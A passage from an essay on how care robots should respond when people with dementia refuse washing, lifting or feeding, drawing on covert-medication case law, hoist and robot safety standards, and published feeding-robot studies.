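A drawback of this rule is that the truth can be cruel in later dementia. Some carers tell a person who asks for a dead parent that "they'll come tomorrow". A robot could often avoid both the lie and the cruelty by saying "Tell me about them". If that doesn't comfort the person, a nurse may decide that a white lie is kinder. But the nurse would be lying to relieve distress, and a robot doesn't need permission to lie to finish a wash.

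If a person shows signs of distress while being washed, the robot should stop persuading as well as washing. It should not withdraw its sponge and keep explaining the benefits of clean hair. Observers could watch recordings, mark the first sign that someone is upset, and measure how long the robot keeps talking afterwards. Crying and shouting would be fairly easy to mark, but two observers might well disagree about a woman who turns to the wall and goes quiet.

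With these limits, some people will go unwashed whom a more insistent robot could have persuaded. That is acceptable for washing hair, but if someone refuses care for the wound, the nurse will have to deal with the refusal and may be tempted to use concealment.

### Why carers hide medicine

Covert medication is the established form of concealment in care. Carers crush a tablet into food or stir a liquid into a drink, and the person takes it without knowing. *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* makes the main argument for it, which is that hiding medicine is better than restraint or no treatment. It also acknowledges that in severe dementia, restraining someone for one dose won't make the next dose any easier. Carers might therefore have to restrain the person every day to give a daily tablet. University Hospital Southampton's *Covert treatment* similarly compares hiding medicine with injecting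 a patient while staff hold them down.

These comparisons are persuasive only after carers have tried everything else, including asking whether she needs the medicine. Concealment is also tempting because it is easy. In research reviewed in *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, staff regarded it as less invasive than coercing residents, but also as less time-consuming. Force is at least hard to ignore, because the woman can scream and her daughter will hear. If the tablet is hidden in the jam, the woman has the most reason to object but doesn't know it is there.

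Hiding medicine also removes a safety check. One resident told Garratt and colleagues that she had refused a medicine from temporary staff because it wasn't hers. If they had crushed it into her lunch, the mistake might have gone unnoticed. She was clear-headed, but someone with dementia may also recognise a strange tablet, or refuse because swallowing hurts. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that between 52% and 99% of recorded refusals had no note of how or why they happened. Carers can't tell whether concealment is necessary without knowing why the person refuses.

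English practice includes several steps meant to prevent misuse. Someone must first assess whether the person has capacity to decide about this medicine, because nobody may trick a person who has capacity into taking it. Health professionals and family then meet to decide whether the medicine, and hiding it, are in her best interests. A pharmacist advises whether the drug is still safe and effective when crushed or mixed with food. This advice matters because the review of aged care facilities reports concern that workers with little training were altering doses. Staff record the decision and the plan, and set a date to review them.

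It is hard to say how common covert medication is. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* cites a survey published in 2000 in which 71% of 34 English wards and homes caring for people with dementia hid medicine in food. The figure doesn't show how many residents received it, and it is more than 25 years old. *Monitoring Initiation and Administration of Covert Medication(s) for Service Users* (Hammed, Kinch and Rajamani, 2024) reports an audit of the records of 21 patients whom one Nottinghamshire dementia ward had started on covert medication plans in 18 months. The practice has therefore continued, but counting official plans leaves out any medicine that staff hide without approval.

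### Hidden sedatives and hidden hormones

The Court of Protection case *AG v BMBC* (2016) shows how easily the safeguards can fail. AG was a 92-year-old woman in a care home whose staff secretly gave her sedatives, first promethazine and then diazepam. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty*, nobody seemed to have properly considered the first drug before starting it or reviewed the decision to hide it. The home had official authorisation to deprive AG of her liberty, but apparently did not tell the authorising body when it changed drugs. No relative, representative or social worker appeared to have been involved in the decision.

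District Judge Bellamy called covert medication a serious interference with a person's autonomy. He said carers should use it only in exceptional circumstances and must fully consult health professionals and family. For authorisations lasting more than six months, he wanted regular reviews, possibly monthly, and another review after any change to the covert medication. If those involved cannot agree, he said, they should apply to the court at once. He also cited NICE guidance, which requires a best-interests meeting beforehand unless the need is urgent. A district judge's decision does not bind other courts, but this one is a useful guide to good practice.

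Judges have sometimes approved outright deception. In *Re AB*, also from 2016, the court allowed carers to deceive a woman who lacked capacity so that she would take her medication. Ruck Keene warns in *Court of Protection approves administration of medication by deception* that the decision depends so heavily on its facts that it offers little immediate practical guidance.

The case of a young woman known as A shows what concealment can achieve and how hard it is to end. A had a mild learning disability, autism, epilepsy and a condition that prevented her from going through puberty without hormone treatment. According to the Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication)* (2024), she lacked capacity to decide about the treatment and refused it. In 2019 a judge moved her into a care home after finding that her mother was either failing to encourage her to take it or dissuading her. In September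 2020, after 15 months of failed persuasion, the judge authorised covert treatment at a hearing from which her mother was excluded. Staff offered A the tablets openly every day, and when she refused, they crushed them into her food.

By 2022 the treatment had taken A through puberty, a permanent benefit, but her doctor advised lifelong hormones to protect her bones and heart. A new judge, Mr Justice Poole, told her mother about the tablets and concluded that staff could not hide them indefinitely. In 2024 he decided that the covert treatment should stop, that A should learn about it, and that she should go home. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v A, B and the Hospital Trust*, he reasoned that the remaining benefits no longer justified such severe restrictions.

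A's consultant had compared telling her the truth to deliberately stepping on a landmine. Poole thought she would probably find out anyway: "All it takes is for one person to make one mistake on one day." He preferred her to find out in a planned way, and thought honesty might be the best chance of persuading her to take the tablets willingly.

The Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the final hearing, reports that A went home that July and was taking the hormones by choice in October. Her mother's barrister said A's mother had persuaded her within a day. A blood test in September had not shown the expected hormone levels, but a doctor advised against giving the result much weight because A had been unwell. She still refused to see the consultant.

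A was told the truth at the same time as she returned home and was reunited with her mother. Any of these might have changed her mind, so the change can't be credited to honesty alone. Hiding the medicine had also brought about puberty, which years of persuasion had not. The case gives some support to hiding medicine when carers can achieve a large benefit in a limited time, and much less to hiding it for the rest of someone's life.

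In May 2020, a court summary recorded that A had not showered for about two months and refused to change her clothes. Professionals blamed her mother's influence, but Martin suspects that the abrupt separation from her mother had made A worse. If so, no trick for getting her into the shower would have dealt with the cause.

Davidson (2023), in *Cloak & dagger in the Court of Protection?*, objects to the lack of legal safeguards around covert medication and questions whether the court acted lawfully in excluding A's mother. Poole himself acknowledged that the hearings held without her had no dissenting party, and so no prospect of an appeal. A family deciding at home whether to use a robot covertly would have even less outside scrutiny.

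### Washing someone who is asleep

Suppose the nurse proposes something similar for the woman's wound. The robot would wait until she fell asleep or a sedative took effect, and then clean her. The guidance and judgments on covert medication don't cover this, so the comparison has to be made by argument.

Part of it holds, because the nurse, the daughter and a doctor could agree beforehand that the wound needs cleaning, record exactly what the robot may do, and review the plan after a week. The robot would then not have to weigh her refusal against the harm. Someone could still offer her the wash openly each day, as A's carers did with the tablets, and the robot could log every wash. Such a plan could never cover washing her hair, because greasy hair is not an exceptional circumstance.

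Care given during sleep does not always override a refusal. If someone willingly accepts clean pads during the day, a carer who changes one at night without fully waking them is being considerate. But if they refused the change at bedtime and a robot waits until they fall asleep to do it, the robot is overriding their refusal.

The comparison with hidden medication fails mainly because people can feel themselves being washed. A well-hidden tablet may go unnoticed, as A's apparently did for years. A wet cloth between the woman's legs could wake her in the dark, with a machine holding her hip. That might frighten her more than a struggle in daylight, when she could at least see the nurse's face.

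Deeper sedation would make her less likely to wake, but it would add the drug's own risks and take away the robot's best warning that it is hurting her. A woman who is awake flinches when the sponge presses on broken skin. Under sedation she may not, and the robot could injure her without detecting it. She also couldn't refuse, so a robot that relies on her refusal to know when to stop would keep going.

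She would also be more likely to find out, since she could wake with damp skin or a fresh dressing and realize that someone had touched her in the night. She might then become afraid to sleep, just as a person who discovers medicine in her food may become afraid to eat. If she had advanced dementia, she might forget the event but still become warier of the robot and refuse care that she used to accept.

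Concealment is also impractical for this wound. Faeces damage skin so quickly that waiting for her to fall asleep defeats much of the purpose of cleaning her. Sedating her every time she soils herself would keep her drugged for much of the day, and AG's case shows how a sedative can become routine without anyone properly deciding that it should. A doctor might still judge that cleaning a deep, painful wound requires sedation once or twice. Someone would then have to stay and watch her breathing, and a nurse would be a better choice than the robot to clean the wound.

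## What a robot should do when a person resists during a lift

A robot that is washing the woman can nearly always stop safely by taking its sponge away. But if she starts to struggle during a lift, halfway between her bed and a chair, a robot that stops moving will leave her hanging in its arms, and one that lets go will drop her. A lifting robot therefore needs both a rule to stop when she refuses and a way to get her to a safe abort state, a position in which it can break off the task and leave her supported and unharmed.

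### The phases of a transfer

Suppose the robot slides its arms under the woman's back and thighs, lifts her off the bed, turns, and lowers her into a wheelchair. As it moves, the nearest position where it can safely stop changes, and so do the dangers of each way it could respond if she resists.

| Phase | Nearest safe abort state | Danger of freezing | Danger of reversing | Danger of lowering straight down | Danger of finishing |
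|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms going under her | Lying on the bed, arms withdrawn | The arms pin her | The arms drag on her skin | None, as the bed already holds her | A whole lift against her will |
| Lifting | Lying on the bed | She slips, or the grip hurts | Small while the bed is below her | The same as reversing | The longest time in the air |
| Turning | The bed or the chair | She hangs over the floor | A jolt, or her legs hit the bed | She lands on the bed's edge or the floor | More time in the air |
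| Lowering | Sitting in the chair | She slides off the front of the seat | She goes back up into the air | The same as finishing | Her hands or feet catch on the chair |
| Letting go | Sitting securely, arms withdrawn | The arms pin her in the chair | A second lift begins | None, as the chair already holds her | She tips forward if the arms leave too soon |

The most important change during a lift comes when the mattress stops carrying the person's weight. Until then, the robot can respond to a refusal by withdrawing its arms. Afterwards, it can no longer make her safe just by leaving her alone, and even putting her back to bed means handling her against her will for several seconds.

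A robot can stop more safely partway through turning someone in bed than partway through lifting them. Inquirer's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's aging population* describes a Tokyo demonstration in which the humanoid AIREC put one hand on a man's knee and another on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side. The mattress supported him throughout, so the robot could have stopped at almost any moment without dropping him.

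### Resistance at second 12

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the woman weighs 60 kg, and the robot takes ten seconds each to lift, turn and lower her. It raises her 30 cm above a bed that is 50 cm high. Two seconds into the turn, she shouts and pushes against the robot's chest. For each second she struggles in the air, she has a 1% chance of slipping.

| Response at second 12 | Time to safety | Where she ends up | Chance of a slip |
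|---|---|---|---|
| Lower straight down, if the bed is still under her | 10 s | Bed | 10% |
| Turn back and lower | 12 s | Bed | 11% |
| Finish the transfer | 18 s | Chair | 17% |
| Lower her to the floor | 27 s | Floor | 24% |
| Freeze until a carer comes in five minutes | At least 300 s | Still in the robot's arms | 95% |

Freezing is by far the worst choice. The 95% estimate is probably too high, because she would tire and struggle less, but even a tenth of the risk per second would give a 26% chance of a slip over five minutes. Letting go would be quickest, but she would hit the floor after 0.4 seconds at about four metres per second.

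Lowering her straight down is two seconds faster than turning back first, but it works only if her whole body is still over the mattress. After a fifth of a turn, her head or legs may already be past the edge. Unless the robot can check this, it should turn back first.

In this example, turning back at second *t* takes *t* seconds and finishing takes 30 − *t*, so finishing is quicker after second 15. But the quicker route isn't always safer, because a sudden change of direction might loosen the robot's grip or frighten her more. If turning back raised the chance of a slip to more than about 1.5% per second, finishing would be safer even at second 12. She might also calm down, though, once she saw she was going back to bed. Researchers would have to measure these effects before a robot could take them into account.

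### Stopping and lowering

Engineers distinguish a protective stop, which the machine triggers when a reading passes a limit, from an emergency stop, which a person triggers. Both halt the machine without lowering the person. Robot arms with working brakes hold their position, but arms without brakes sag or fall when they lose power.

Makers of patient hoists, which usually lift people in a fabric sling, treat stopping and lowering as separate functions. On the ceiling hoist in *GH3 quick guide*, one pull on a red strap stops the motor, after which only the emergency lowering works. A prolonged pull on the strap lowers the patient. Invacare's Robin hoist has a similar strap, which the carer holds until the patient reaches a safe position. Another Invacare hoist, the Isa Compact, has a mechanical back-up for lowering the patient if the power fails. According to its manual, carers should always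 lower the patient onto a supporting surface, and using the back-up repeatedly makes the descent much faster.

A lifting robot needs both functions too, preferably on separate controls that a panicking carer can't confuse. Emergency lowering should work without mains power, and the robot or the carer has to check what is underneath. But emergency lowering is meant for a machine that has failed. If the woman resists while the robot is working normally, it should use its ordinary controlled movements, which are gentler and let it control where it sets her down.

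Hoists also have an advantage when they stop, because the sling still holds the person, whereas a robot has to keep its grip and its balance. Miller, Almheiri and the other developers of AIREC's lifting software prefer a humanoid because one machine could help with many care tasks. That is a reasonable argument for most users, but a hoist with a carer beside it looks safer for someone who often struggles while being lifted.

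### What the safety standards require

The international standards body ISO has separate standards for hoists and care robots. *Assistive products — Hoists for the transfer of disabled persons* (2021), the final draft of the hoist standard's third edition, added a requirement for emergency lowering on mobile hoists and on those that raise people to stand. It also has requirements for lifting and lowering speeds and for preventing the hoist from trapping parts of the body. It covers "hoists with robotic features", which combine information technology, sensing with controlled movement, and some autonomy. A humanoid that carries people in its arms might meet that definition, though the standard lists only conventional hoists and their slings and seats.

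The published standard for care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It applies to mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. Its subjects include speed and force limits, emergency stops, and the difference between allowed and unintended contact.

A revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is at or near publication. In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue still listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, but *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition. The draft that ISO circulated in 2024 has sections on stopping, force control, power failure, instability while carrying loads and autonomous decisions, but no separate section on what to do when a person objects.

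The new edition may not help much with lifting. According to its German abstract, the draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for transporting people with service robots. ISO is also preparing a standard for hazards that service and industrial robots share, but it excludes lifting people. Neither covers medical robots. A humanoid that lifts patients could therefore be left without a suitable standard, because the hoist standard was not written for robot arms and the robot standards leave out lifting.

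European law comes closer to what a lift requires because it treats reaching safety as a separate action from stopping. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery who receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of NSAI, the Irish standards body. During a lift, however, a supervisor who has to read an alert first would probably be too slow, so the robot must be able to reach safety by itself.

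### AIREC's lift from bed to wheelchair

The most advanced published test of an unaided lift, AIREC's transfer of a mannequin from bed to wheelchair, fell well short of lifting a real person. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, a quarter of the weight of the woman in the example. Miller and colleagues had also loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task.

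The team trained the software in simulation, where it received the position of the body and adjusted the robot's movements 30 times a second. On the real robot, they replayed recorded movements at a third of that rate, so a ten-second simulated transfer would take about 30 seconds, as in the example.

This kind of replay is called open-loop because no information about the result returns to the controller. The recording fixes each command in advance, so at second 12 the robot would receive the same command whether the mannequin lay still or a real woman in its place was hitting the robot's chest. The robot couldn't turn back, because the recording contains only the movements toward the chair. Even with a mannequin that couldn't resist, replaying the same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

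A struggling person could still trigger AIREC's protective stops. The robot halts if its balance point leaves a 12 cm square, or if a joint exceeds its limits for torque (turning force) or position. Its only response to strong resistance would therefore be to freeze, the worst choice in the example. The joint limits often halted the robot while lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, and the team found no direct way to prevent this. A person might then be left half on the seat, unable to sit back or get up.

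AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults. Miller and colleagues estimate that each shoulder would need about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50 kg person, but each is rated for only 220. They seem to have assumed that each arm carries the person's whole weight. If both arms shared the weight equally, each shoulder would need about 245 newton-metres, which is still above its rating.

Stronger robots exist. *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on coordinating assistive devices for transfers, mentions earlier two-armed machines that could carry up to 80 kg. The Beijing prototype that lifted a man in August can carry 90 kg, although its developer told 北京日报 that the company was still working on joint strength, stability and safety. The early Japanese lifting robots needed a carer for parts of the job, such as raising the person's legs, so someone was there to notice a refusal.

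### Training a robot to hold on

Giving the robot feedback would solve only part of the problem. In their simulations, where the software could react, Miller and colleagues applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the person's chest to prepare the robot for unexpected movements such as spasms. The robot learned to wrap a hand over the person's shoulder and hold them closer to its body.

A tighter hold is sensible during a spasm, and it might also prevent a fall if the woman pushed the robot while being lifted. But if she pushed because she wanted to get down, the robot would still tighten its hold and carry her to the chair. Its training rewarded it for reaching the chair and keeping the person close on the way, but not for going back. To make it respond to a refusal, engineers would have to add the bed as a possible destination and train it with simulated people who change their minds.

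Rewarding a robot for completing a transfer doesn't make it handle the person safely, let alone respect what they want. A comparison version of the software without the team's extra guidance sometimes threw the simulated person towards the wheelchair or carried them upside down by the ankles.

Passing control to a human operator would not reliably help either. The team had an expert try to lift the mannequin by remote control, using a puppet whose movements the robot copied, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the expert could react. A remote carer could tell the robot to go back to the bed, but the robot should carry out the movement itself.

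### Robots that respond to force

Robots that dress or wash people can react to much smaller forces. The dressing arm that Rafiq and colleagues built stops when the force passes 35 newtons, then lets the wearer push it away. A lifting robot can't use such a limit, because a 60 kg woman weighs about 590 newtons. It would have to detect a change from the expected load, but a 40-newton push changes the load by only about 7%, and she might cause the same change by shifting her hips.

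Touch sensors along the arms and chest would help the robot tell the weight of her legs from a hand pushing it away. Miller and colleagues call such sensing essential for future versions. Waseda University's *Human Assistance Group*, part of the AIREC project, published a 2026 paper on fitting touch sensors to the robot, but those sensors are for taking a pulse. The group's dressing research from the same year uses cameras to track feet and clothing, which could show a foot pulling away but not how hard it is pushing.

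A robot can also give way to force without first working out what caused it. Under compliant control, an arm behaves like a spring, so that the force it exerts is

*F* = *kx*,

where *k* is its stiffness and *x* is how far the person has pushed it from its planned path. Suppose a washing arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. If the woman pushes it back by 5 cm, it presses on her with only 10 newtons. An arm ten times as stiff would press with 100.

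The soft arm is much better for washing, but it would be useless for lifting. A load of 590 newtons would make its spring sag by almost three metres, and even the stiff spring would sag by 30 cm. A lifting robot therefore has to compensate for her weight and stay firm vertically, while giving way a little if she pushes sideways. If she struggles, her weight shifts from one arm to the other, so the robot has to keep adjusting the compensation.

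Research on learning these skills is at an early stage. Miller and colleagues cite work on two-armed robots that learn to bathe bed-bound people, but group it with other reinforcement-learning systems that have so far moved only single limbs in simulation. *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024) instead trains a robot on human demonstrations of movements such as sitting someone up, using sensory information from the robot's own body. Miller and colleagues think that copying a demonstrated movement limits how well a robot can react to unpredictable people. To respond to resistance, a robot must sense the force and know another safe way to move.

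### Finishing the movement or finishing the task

Once the woman is in the air, the robot may keep moving her over her objection only to get her to safety by the least risky route. Her daughter's wish to have her up for breakfast does not justify continuing. At second 12, the robot should normally take her back to bed. At second 25, with five seconds of lowering left, it should usually finish putting her in the chair.

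Once she is safely in the chair, the robot should withdraw its arms and alert a carer. She will be sitting in the chair she refused, which may look as if the robot has simply overruled her, but it shouldn't go on to wheel her to breakfast or start washing her. Nor should it immediately lift her back to bed, since she might resist that lift too.

Someone who believes that a robot must always stop when a person refuses can accept that it should first bring the person to the nearest safe position. Similarly, a taxi driver whose passenger shouts "stop" on a motorway should pull over at the first safe place. Doing so wouldn't be ignoring the passenger, but driving on to the original destination because it was only ten minutes away would be.

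When the bed and the chair are about equally safe, the robot should return the person to the bed, because that undoes the move she objected to. Testers should check that the robot can do this by interrupting lifts at many different moments, using weighted manikins that move. A robot that can't reverse shouldn't lift anyone who might change their mind. Without these tests, manufacturers might have a reason to neglect reversing. If a robot reversed clumsily, finishing would nearly always be safer, so it could complete almost every transfer on safety grounds.

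The robot should also check for a refusal while it can still stop easily. It could ask the person before sliding its arms under her, then take up a little of her weight while the mattress still supports most of it, pause and ask again. The second check matters because she may not understand the word "lift" until she feels the arms tighten. If she pushes or says no at either check, the robot should withdraw its arms. A move to a chair can nearly always wait, and a nurse can clean a soiled wound in bed.

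These checks won't prevent every struggle. A woman with advanced dementia may lean willingly into the robot's arms and be terrified seconds later because she has forgotten why she is off the ground. A carer should be at her bedside before the lift starts, ready to hold her hand and tell the robot to turn back. If she has panicked during more than one lift, the carers should stop using the robot to lift her, even if she seems willing when each lift begins.

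## Refusal of food and drink

A feeding robot can stop far more safely than a lifting robot because it can withdraw the spoon at once. Missing one lunch may just leave a person hungry, but someone who keeps refusing food and drink will die. Forced feeding is also more dangerous than forced washing, because food pushed into an unwilling mouth can choke the person or enter their airway (aspiration), which can lead to pneumonia.

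Forcing a spoon on her wouldn't achieve much either, because she has to swallow the food herself, whereas a nurse can clean a wound while she struggles. The best-interests argument for brief, slight force therefore hardly applies to spoon-feeding, even though refusing all food is more dangerous than refusing any wash. *Tube Feeding in Individuals with Advanced Dementia*, a medical review, strongly recommends against force-feeding anyone. Her carers instead have to find out why she is refusing and decide whether to feed her some other way.

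### Why people with advanced dementia refuse food

More than 85% of people with advanced dementia have eating problems, according to research cited in *Feeding-related hospitalizations and outcomes in advanced dementia* (Ramalho, Rocha and colleagues, 2026). *Palliative Care in Advanced Dementia* describes people who hold food in their mouths, stop chewing or spit it out. It cites one group in which 42% had difficulty swallowing in the last month of life. It also advises carers to check for infection, pain, mouth disease, stroke and the side effects of medicines when someone starts eating less.

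Some causes are less obvious. *Understanding mealtime behavioral problems in nursing home residents living with dementia* lists depression, tiredness, disliking the feel of the spoon and failing to recognise food. The right response depends on the cause:

| Possible cause | What a carer might see | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble swallowing | She coughs or holds food in her cheek | Stop and ask for a swallowing assessment |
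| Sore mouth | She eats yoghurt but spits out toast | Look in her mouth and treat the pain |
| Infection, stroke or a new medicine | She stops eating over a day or two | Call a nurse or doctor that day |
| Not recognising food | She stares at the spoon | Let her see, smell and hold the food |
| Tiredness | She eats breakfast but refuses supper | Offer more when she is alert |
| Dying | She has declined for weeks and wants almost nothing | Keep her mouth moist and offer sips if she wants them |

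These signs overlap, and misreading them can do serious harm. A woman with an infected tooth may starve because of a problem a dentist could treat if carers assume she is dying, while a dying woman may spend her last days in hospital having tests if they assume her illness is treatable. Even specialists find this hard. In *The associations of palliative care experts regarding food refusal*, 62.3% of the professionals surveyed said they often met patients who refused to eat. The study recommends ruling out depression and other causes before concluding that a refusal is part of dying.

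### Hand feeding, comfort feeding and tubes

In careful hand feeding, a carer sits with the person, offers small mouthfuls at her pace and waits for her to swallow. Comfort feeding uses the same technique but aims for comfort and pleasure instead of a calorie target. *Comfort feeding only* (2010) proposed that name to make decisions clearer for families considering a feeding tube. CU Anschutz's *The Dilemma Comfort Feeding Presents* gives an example of a comfort feeding order, in which a doctor told carers not to wake the patient for meals and to stop if she fell asleep or showed signs of aspiration.

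Hand feeding has limits. In *Tube feeding in advanced dementia*, South African speech-language therapists did not report that it improved swallowing. Ways of encouraging people to eat also do not work for everyone. *How do we provide good mealtime care for people with dementia* includes a small study in which carers hummed during meals, and one resident ate more while the other ate less.

A feeding tube runs through the nose or the wall of the abdomen, so the person doesn't have to open her mouth or swallow. Studies have not found that tubes help people with advanced dementia live longer. Ramalho and colleagues examined the records of 178 such patients admitted to a Portuguese hospital in early 2023. Of the 76 in the tube-feeding group, 25% died within 30 days, compared with 12.8% of the 102 others, a few of whom had used a tube temporarily. Complications were also more common with tubes,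 at 18.4% compared with 3.9%.

The tubes may not have caused the extra deaths. The tube-fed patients had slightly worse prognostic scores to begin with, and doctors may have chosen tubes for people who were already deteriorating. A larger study described in *A Narrative Review of Oral Hygiene and Pulmonary Health Amid Dysphagia* compared feeding through a nasal tube with careful hand feeding in 764 patients. Survival at one year was similar, but 60% of the tube-fed patients developed pneumonia, compared with 48% of those fed by hand. Randomised trials would be more convincing, but Ramalho and colleagues think they would be unethical in such vulnerable patients.

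Stall, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Enteral tube feeding in people with advanced dementia*, report that professional guidelines recommend careful oral feeding instead of tubes, and that tube use has fallen in the UK, Europe and Canada. The American Geriatrics Society (2014) adds that carers should adapt the surroundings and the way they feed each person. Tubes may also reintroduce force because, according to *Eating difficulties are a part of the natural progression of advanced dementia*, they may lead to more use of restraints.

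Practice doesn't always follow the guidance. In the Portuguese hospital, 27% of the patients already had a feeding tube through the nose when they arrived. *Clinical Outcomes of Tube Feeding vs. Hand Feeding in Advanced Dementia* predicts that tube feeding will become more common as carers become scarcer, partly because it takes less of their time. This is a good reason to develop feeding robots, provided they can feed people as patiently as a good carer does.

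### Margot Bentley's open mouth

The best-known legal case about spoon-feeding someone with advanced dementia concerned Margot Bentley, a former nurse in British Columbia. In 1991 she signed a statement asking to be allowed to die if she became extremely disabled with no reasonable hope of recovery. The statement included the words "no nourishment or liquids". By 2015 she was 83 and in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease. She had not spoken since 2010 and did not seem to recognise anyone.

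Staff at her care home fed her by resting a spoon or glass on her lower lip. If she opened her mouth, they gave her the food or drink and she swallowed it. If she kept her mouth closed, they tried again, and stopped after a couple of attempts. Her family asked the courts to end the feeding, knowing that she would then die.

The trial judge refused the family's request in 2014. He presumed, as the law required, that she had the capacity to accept or refuse food, and found that her family had not proved otherwise. Because she preferred certain flavours and ate different amounts at different times, he concluded that her behaviour showed consent. He also found the 1991 statement unclear, since "no nourishment" probably meant no artificial feeding. A second statement, which her husband found in 2011, refused tube feeding but asked for "basic care", which arguably included spoon-feeding, according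 to Mondaq's *Spoon feeding is not health care*.

In the appeal of *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* (2015), the family argued that touching the patient's lip with the spoon was battery, meaning physical contact without consent. They said staff had touched her before she agreed to anything, and the judge had then used her response to justify the touch. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia replied that separating the offer from the feeding was artificial, and that staff stayed within her consent because they stopped when her mouth remained closed. It held that courts should give effect to a patient's wishes in the "here and now", even when these conflict with earlier instructions.

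The court's reply is reasonable for spoon-feeding, because it is hard to offer food to someone who can't speak except by bringing it to her mouth. It would be dangerous as a general rule. If carers carried a struggling woman to the bath and she then relaxed in the warm water, that wouldn't show that she had agreed to be carried.

Another objection is that her mouth may have opened by reflex. The court quoted a description of the last stage of Alzheimer's disease that mentions primitive reflexes. But she kept her mouth closed for the dental hygienist, and a simple reflex wouldn't easily explain her taste for particular flavours. So there is fairly good evidence that she was expressing a preference.

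The evidence that she was making a decision is much weaker. Liking one flavour more than another doesn't show that she understood she would die without food. All About Estates' *Can Alzheimer’s Patients Consent to Care Without Speaking?* describes her as "supposedly consenting", but "assenting" would be more accurate. The trial judge said he would have refused the family's request even if she had lacked capacity, because he did not think the province's law allowed earlier wishes or substitute decision-makers to end basic care that was keeping her alive.

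In the Bentley case, the care home and health authority argued that staff had to respect Bentley's choice to open her mouth. A further argument for their position is that stopping by mistake would be irreversible, whereas a person who is still offered food can refuse the next offer. However, the doctor who wrote the comfort-feeding order in the CU Anschutz article worried that continuing was keeping the patient alive in a state that everyone agreed she would not have wanted. *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm* (Hall, 2015) discusses the Bentley case as a conflict between Bentley's present choices and her earlier living will. The courts favoured her present choices, but philosophers still disagree about which should prevail.

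Under the reasoning in Bentley, a robot could treat an open mouth as permission only if similar conditions were met. Each opening would permit one spoonful, and the robot would have to stop after a couple of refusals. Humans would first have to decide whether the person should be fed by hand at all, particularly if she had left clear instructions against it. The robot would also have to recognise what the open mouth meant. A carer can usually tell when someone is yawning, snoring or shouting "no", but software that measures only the gap between the lips would count all of these as permission.

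### How feeding robots time a bite

Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) write in *WAFFLE* that opening the mouth is the most common signal in research on feeding robots. Their system instead uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat. It uses one second of data at a time to predict how long the user will take to be ready for the next bite. The arm stops if the prediction is above a threshold, normally six seconds, and otherwise moves closer. Talking, chewing and large head movements therefore tend to stop the arm.

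The predictions were off by 2.8 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds from always guessing the average. People liked the system anyway, perhaps because many moments are acceptable for a bite. Of 15 people without impairments who ate alone with it, 13 said the timing was right, compared with nine when they had to open their mouths and none when the robot fed them every 45 seconds. Two people with motor impairments also tried it at home and liked it.

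The same signals could be misleading if the user had advanced dementia. The arm advances when chewing and head movement subside, but someone who has stopped chewing may still have food in her mouth, and someone lying still may be asleep. In the home version, the arm also always finished the movement once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. The team added this because earlier users had accidentally stopped the spoon by opening their mouths for it. With someone who may change her mind, though, the robot most needs to respond to a turned head in those last 5 cm.

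*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that says "Please open your mouth when ready" and waits. When its force sensor detects that the user has taken the bite, it withdraws. If it detects a head outside the expected area, it enters a safety state. But by default it locates the head only once, before moving in, so it could miss it if the person then turns their head. For people who can't lean forward, it tracks the head continuously and places the food inside the mouth.

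The feeding robot FEAST served six meals to two people at home, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury. It delivered about 93% of bites successfully, and researchers had to intervene 18 times. After each bite, the robot starts fetching another unless the user stops it within ten seconds. One user extended this delay to 100 seconds and still felt hurried during a conversation. A woman with advanced dementia would be unable to change the delay, so a robot feeding her should never treat silence as a request for more food.

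In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues list "User no longer wants the bite" among the events a feeding robot must handle. As their robot approaches the face, it stops if the force exceeds one newton, about the weight of 100 g. Users can also pause it or send it back through a web app. Five participants and a co-researcher with motor impairments each ate a meal with it, and the co-researcher then used it at home for ten more meals.

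This robot's weakness for dementia care is how it withdraws. It normally waits for an instruction before moving away from the mouth, and its automatic setting moves it away once the fork is empty. If a woman with dementia clamped her mouth shut and couldn't use the app, the full fork could stay in front of her face. A robot for her would need to treat a closed mouth or a turned head as an instruction to withdraw.

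No published trial of a feeding robot seems to have set out to test people with dementia. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, Osal and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-week trial by the manufacturer in which all 15 users with severely impaired arms became better at feeding themselves, with no adverse events. The trial excluded people whose cognitive impairments would have prevented meaningful participation. *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an earlier Obi with 11 older adults who lived in an independent living facility and controlled the robot by speech. These results show that feeding robots can give more independence to people who can direct them, but provide almost no evidence about feeding someone who can't.

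### What the robot should record and report

A feeding robot for someone with advanced dementia should record each offer: the time, the food and its texture, what she did, and whether she swallowed. It should describe her behaviour without guessing the reason, as in this invented example:

| Time | Offered | What she did | Swallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Porridge | Opened her mouth for 9 of 10 offers | 9 spoonfuls |
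| 12:30 | Chicken pieces | Chewed once, spat it out, then turned away twice | None |
| 12:50 | Yoghurt | Opened her mouth for all 6 offers | 6 spoonfuls |
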